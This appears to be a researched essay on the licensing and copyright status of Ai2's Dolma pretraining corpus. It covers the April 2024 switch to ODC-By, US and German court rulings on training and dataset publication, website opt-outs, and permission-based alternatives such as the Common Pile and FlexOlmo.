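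Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-By on 15 April 2024. In its announcement, Ai2 said that researchers had used the corpus in unexpected ways, including to train multilingual models, and that their feedback had shown the need for a more flexible licence. It did not mention the dispute over the term "open source", which the change helped to settle. A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, cited the new licence as a reason to think that OLMo would probably meet the organisation's definition of open-source AI.

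| | ImpACT, medium risk | ODC-By |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the corpus unchanged | forbidden | allowed with attribution |
| Sharing derivatives | allowed if the use restrictions carry over | allowed under any licence, with attribution |
| Restrictions on use | yes | none |
| Public impact reports | required | not required |

The change also applied to copies people had already downloaded, and users who had put ImpACT terms on their own derivatives could drop those terms. Ai2 did not say it had reconsidered the medium-risk rating. It acknowledged that its tools for removing personal information and hateful content were imperfect, and called for continued work on the harms of AI.

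Someone planning a crime would probably have ignored the old terms or lied on the form, so the change removed little protection against the worst misuse. The restrictions mattered more to companies and universities, which have lawyers and need to protect their reputations. Ai2 also lost a way to learn what people were building with Dolma, and grounds for objecting to it. It could not easily restore these protections, because anyone can now pass on copies under the new licence.

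The datasheet in the 2024 paper still presents the licence as a safeguard. It repeats two statements from August 2023, that Soldaini and colleagues restrict who has access to the data and that the licence "prohibits uses that might be deemed discriminatory". But the paper's conclusion and Dolma's current download page both give the licence as ODC-By, which prohibits no such uses. The team updated other parts of the datasheet, replacing the description of ImpACT's terms with a pointer to the download page, so the outdated statements are probably an oversight. They answer the questions about harm and legal compliance, where a reader is most likely to rely on them.

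## Copyright and the permission of authors

ODC-By covers only the rights that Ai2 holds in Dolma as a collection. The texts in it still belong to their authors or publishers, unless the copyright has expired. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people mistake Dolma for an openly licensed dataset because of ODC-By. The paper classes Dolma as "open access", meaning that anyone can download it but its makers do not vouch for the licence of every text.

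### Training on a text and publishing it

US copyright law treats copying a work and distributing it as separate rights, and either act can require permission. If a novelist posts a short story on her website, a developer who trains a model on it makes a copy but may never show that copy to anyone, while a developer who puts the story in a public corpus gives a full copy to everyone who downloads the files.

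Fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying, depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. Courts assess each use separately, so a ruling that training on a corpus is fair does not necessarily cover publishing it. Publication looks harder to defend because the public receives the whole text in readable form. Ai2 could answer that it publishes for research and that few people would download terabytes of data to read one story.

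The main US rulings of 2025 treated these acts separately. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers, Judge William Alsup ruled in June that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the writers suing Meta had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them over a file-sharing network. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where Ross had trained a competing legal search tool on Westlaw's material.

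These were trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts, and none of the defendants had published a training corpus. In a German case closer to Dolma's situation, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that an exception for scientific research allowed LAION to copy his photograph while building a dataset. But unlike Dolma, which contains the texts themselves, LAION's datasets contain captions and links rather than the images, so the court did not have to decide whether LAION could publish copies.

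### The status of each source

| Source | Terms on the text | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | no US copyright | other countries may still protect some books |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Creative Commons BY-SA | users must credit authors and share adaptations on the same terms |
| GitHub code | various permissive licences | many require the copyright notice to stay with the code |
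| Scientific papers | free to read, with varying licences | free access does not always include permission to republish |
| Reddit posts | Reddit's terms for data access as of March 2023 | Reddit later changed them |
| Web pages | mostly unknown | copyright probably protects most of them |

The code came from The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed repositories. Soldaini and colleagues removed the copyright statements at the tops of files because they were repetitive, but kept each file's licence and origin in the metadata. Users can still credit the programmers, but only by checking the metadata.

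For the papers, the datasheet says that authors had licensed their manuscripts for "permissive distribution". *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which Soldaini co-wrote, was stricter. It filtered a newer version of the same collection, peS2o, and kept 6.3 million full-text papers that were in the public domain or had licences allowing anyone to reuse and share them. Dolma took about 39 million documents from an earlier version without such a filter. The two counts are not comparable, because they come from different versions and the smaller count covers only full-text papers, but the need for a filter shows that peS2o as a whole was not openly licensed.

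Pushshift withdrew its archive of Reddit posts after Reddit changed its terms. The team says that Pushshift's files carry the terms in force when they were collected. Whether Reddit's later change affects existing copies depends on Reddit's contracts, which are separate from any copyright that users hold in their posts. By 2025, Ai2 was using Dolma's Reddit text to represent closed data in an experiment. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which Soldaini also co-wrote, notes that people can no longer download the text without restriction.

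Leaving out Books3, a collection of pirated books, was a precaution against lawsuits rather than a rule against using books without permission. It was also easy, since Books3 is a single named collection.

Protected text on the web is much harder to remove. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that large crawls may contain it and say that no current tool can detect it reliably at this scale. Baack and colleagues point out that a Creative Commons notice on a page may apply only to a photograph there, not to the text. A team could avoid having to detect protected text by including only pages with good evidence of permission, but its corpus would be much smaller.

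### The team's reasons for including protected text

Soldaini and colleagues justify publishing Dolma partly on the grounds that all its sources were public and developers already used them for large-scale pretraining. They also describe the law as largely unsettled. Some US legal scholars thought training might be fair use, and in early 2024 Israel and Japan allowed it, although Japan was reconsidering.

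Public access to a work does not give others permission to republish it. The novelist may have posted her story to attract readers to her site, and she can take it down if she changes her mind. Earlier use by other developers does not give permission either, since they may not have had it themselves. However, public access and earlier use do affect how much harm republishing adds, which is probably small for a page that Common Crawl already offers.

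The law is uncertain, which is a reason not to assume that Ai2 broke it. But the fair use scholarship that the team cites is about training, and it gives less support to publishing full copies. By going ahead, Ai2 took a legal risk for itself and also did some harm to authors who would have refused permission.

The team also argues that a corpus built on consent would not resemble the ones behind leading models. This argument is stronger, because scientists who study models trained on unlicensed web text need such text. But ODC-By also lets companies use the collection commercially, which is not necessary for that research.

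### Ai2's comment to the Copyright Office

In August 2023, the month Dolma came out, the U.S. Copyright Office requested public comments in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). Soldaini, Lo, Ai2's chief executive Ali Farhadi and five others signed Ai2's reply, *Allen Institute for AI Response to Notice of Inquiry* (2023). The reply is franker than the Dolma paper, stating that "much or most" of Ai2's training data is copyrighted. Ai2 relied on fair use as well as licences because it could not find and ask everyone who wrote the more than five billion documents.

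In its comment, Ai2 asks the Copyright Office or Congress to affirm that training on protected works is "presumptively fair use". It relies mainly on two cases that the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, lost against HathiTrust and Google. Both defendants had built searchable databases by scanning millions of books without permission. Ai2 reasons that training, like search, has a different purpose from reading and requires copying whole works. It adds that training does not replace those works, because "none of the original work is communicated to the public" in the process.

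That last point does not apply to Dolma, because Google's search showed readers short snippets of protected books, whereas Ai2 publishes full texts. The comment partly answers this objection. It argues that filtering discards most of the raw data and strips out layout, so a training dataset is no substitute for the originals. This is convincing for an illustrated textbook, but a news article or short story is still readable without its fonts and pictures.

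Ai2 also proposed extra questions for courts to ask when a model's output may infringe copyright. Several concern the training data, and Dolma's record on them is mixed.

| Point in favour of fair use, according to Ai2 | Dolma |
|---|---|
| The curator followed opt-outs such as robots.txt | largely, at the time of collection, through Common Crawl |
| Only software can read the distributed data | no, it is plain text |
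| The licence forbids illegal and unethical uses | yes at first, but not since April 2024 |
| The curator removed duplicates, to reduce memorisation | yes |
| The main purpose is scientific or non-profit | yes, though others may use it commercially |

Finally, the comment argues that developers cannot manage without protected text. It counts 228 billion tokens of what it calls non-copyrighted material, less than a tenth of Dolma, and predicts that a model trained only on this would be less capable and less diverse. (Most of that material is in fact under copyright, but with open licences.)

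### What website owners asked for

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of each of three corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, came from websites that restrict automated collection. The study covered about 4,000 of the largest sites and a random sample of 10,000 others. It examined each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid.

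As of April 2024, an estimated 5.6% of Dolma's tokens came from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI company or a web archive. Terms of service restricted an estimated 52.3%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The two figures lead to different conclusions about Dolma because of when the restrictions appeared.

Most of the robots.txt blocks came too late to affect Dolma. Its newest Common Crawl snapshot dates from February 2023, and in the middle of that year only about 1% of tokens in the three corpora came from blocked sites. Blocking rose sharply after OpenAI and Google announced names that site owners could use to block their AI crawlers. Before then, an owner who wanted to stay out of Dolma would have had to block Common Crawl altogether, and few would have known to do so. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier absence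 of a block as consent.

Restrictive terms of service were already common in spring 2023, when the team was downloading its data. They increased by between 26% and 53%, depending on the corpus, in the year to April 2024. Working backwards from 52.3% suggests that roughly 34% to 42% of Dolma's web text came from sites that had such terms in spring 2023, though the margin of error makes this a rough estimate. According to the datasheet, the team followed Common Crawl's terms of use, but the datasheet does not mention those of individual sites. Crawlers generally ignore such terms, and it is uncertain how far a court would enforce them against someone who never agreed to them.

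News publishers have objected most strongly. By April 2024, robots.txt fully blocked nearly 45% of news text on the largest sites, up from 3% a year earlier. News makes up an estimated 23% of Dolma's web tokens, about twice its share of C4, so these publishers have a particular interest in what Ai2 does.

Dolma 3 also uses ODC-By and comes mostly from Common Crawl, so its licence does not change the rights in individual pages. Common Crawl's crawler follows robots.txt, so later snapshots exclude sites that block it, but a new block does not remove a site's pages from older snapshots.

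Following opt-outs also hinders research. Many owners block Common Crawl to keep their text from AI companies, which shuts out academics who use the archive for other purposes. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting owners specify permitted uses, such as search or non-commercial research, instead of requiring them to list every crawler by name.

### How lawsuits reward secrecy

Baack and colleagues report that companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason for revealing less about their data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes two early lawsuits that illustrate why. Richard Kadrey and other authors could base their complaint against Meta on the Pile, whose makers had openly stated that it contained 108 gigabytes of Books3. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs also alleged that the company had trained on pirated books, but had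 only circumstantial evidence because OpenAI had not published its datasets. Publishers of corpora also face legal risk. Kandpal and colleagues note that the Pile was the target of takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that copyright holders use to have infringing copies removed from websites.

Keeping a corpus secret makes a copyright case harder to start, but it does not fully protect the developer. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion even though it had never published its corpus. From an author's point of view, the difficulty of starting a case is a reason to require every developer to disclose its sources, which would end the advantage of hiding them without excusing anyone who infringed.

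Baack and colleagues, many of whom build datasets themselves, propose a "safe harbor" that would give organisations time to correct licensing errors before facing legal consequences. This would help a team that had trusted a wrong licence label, but it would do less for Ai2, which included web pages in Dolma knowing that many were protected by copyright.

### Alternatives based on permission

Soldaini has worked on two projects that avoid some of these problems. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus released in 2025, contains only text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. Its 30 sources include court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates, code and old books. To collect web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, and kept the 537 where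 the licence covered all the text.

They tested the corpus by training two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on it. The version trained on one trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It did well on factual knowledge and code, but worse on some tests of common sense, perhaps because the corpus has few personal blogs and hobby sites. The two-trillion-token version was competitive with Llama 2 and an early OLMo model.

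These results weaken Ai2's 2023 prediction that models would perform worse without unlicensed text, at least at the scale of the first OLMo models, but they do not refute it for larger ones. To reach two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. An open licence is also imperfect evidence of consent to AI training, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge, because many authors chose their licences without AI in mind.

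The second project, FlexOlmo, is for owners who would let a model learn from their text but do not want to hand it over. Shi and colleagues start with a model trained on public data and give a copy to each owner. The owner adds a module, called an expert, and trains it on private text while the public parts stay frozen. Because every expert is trained to work with the same public model, the developers can later combine the experts without pooling the data.

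A component called the router decides which experts handle each token. It represents the token as a list of numbers, *x*, and compares it with a similar list, *r*, for each expert. During training, the router chooses expert *i* over the public expert only if *rᵢ · x + bᵢ* is greater than *r*(public) *· x*. Because *bᵢ* is negative, expert *i* has to match the token clearly better than the public expert does. If an owner withdraws, the developers delete the owner's expert and its entry in the router, which removes the influence of the owner's data without retraining.

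Across 31 tests, the combined model had an average relative improvement of 41% over the public one, and it beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by about 10%. But the experiment only simulated private owners. The "news" expert, for example, was trained on articles from a public web corpus. The results show that the method can work, but not whether publishers would agree to join, or on what terms. In August 2026, Ai2 reported that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark had adapted the design for a national project on Danish-language models.

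FlexOlmo gives data owners more control than Dolma does, but outside researchers have less access to the training text. They can switch an expert off and measure the difference, but they cannot search its training text for leaked test questions, personal details or abuse unless the owner allows it.
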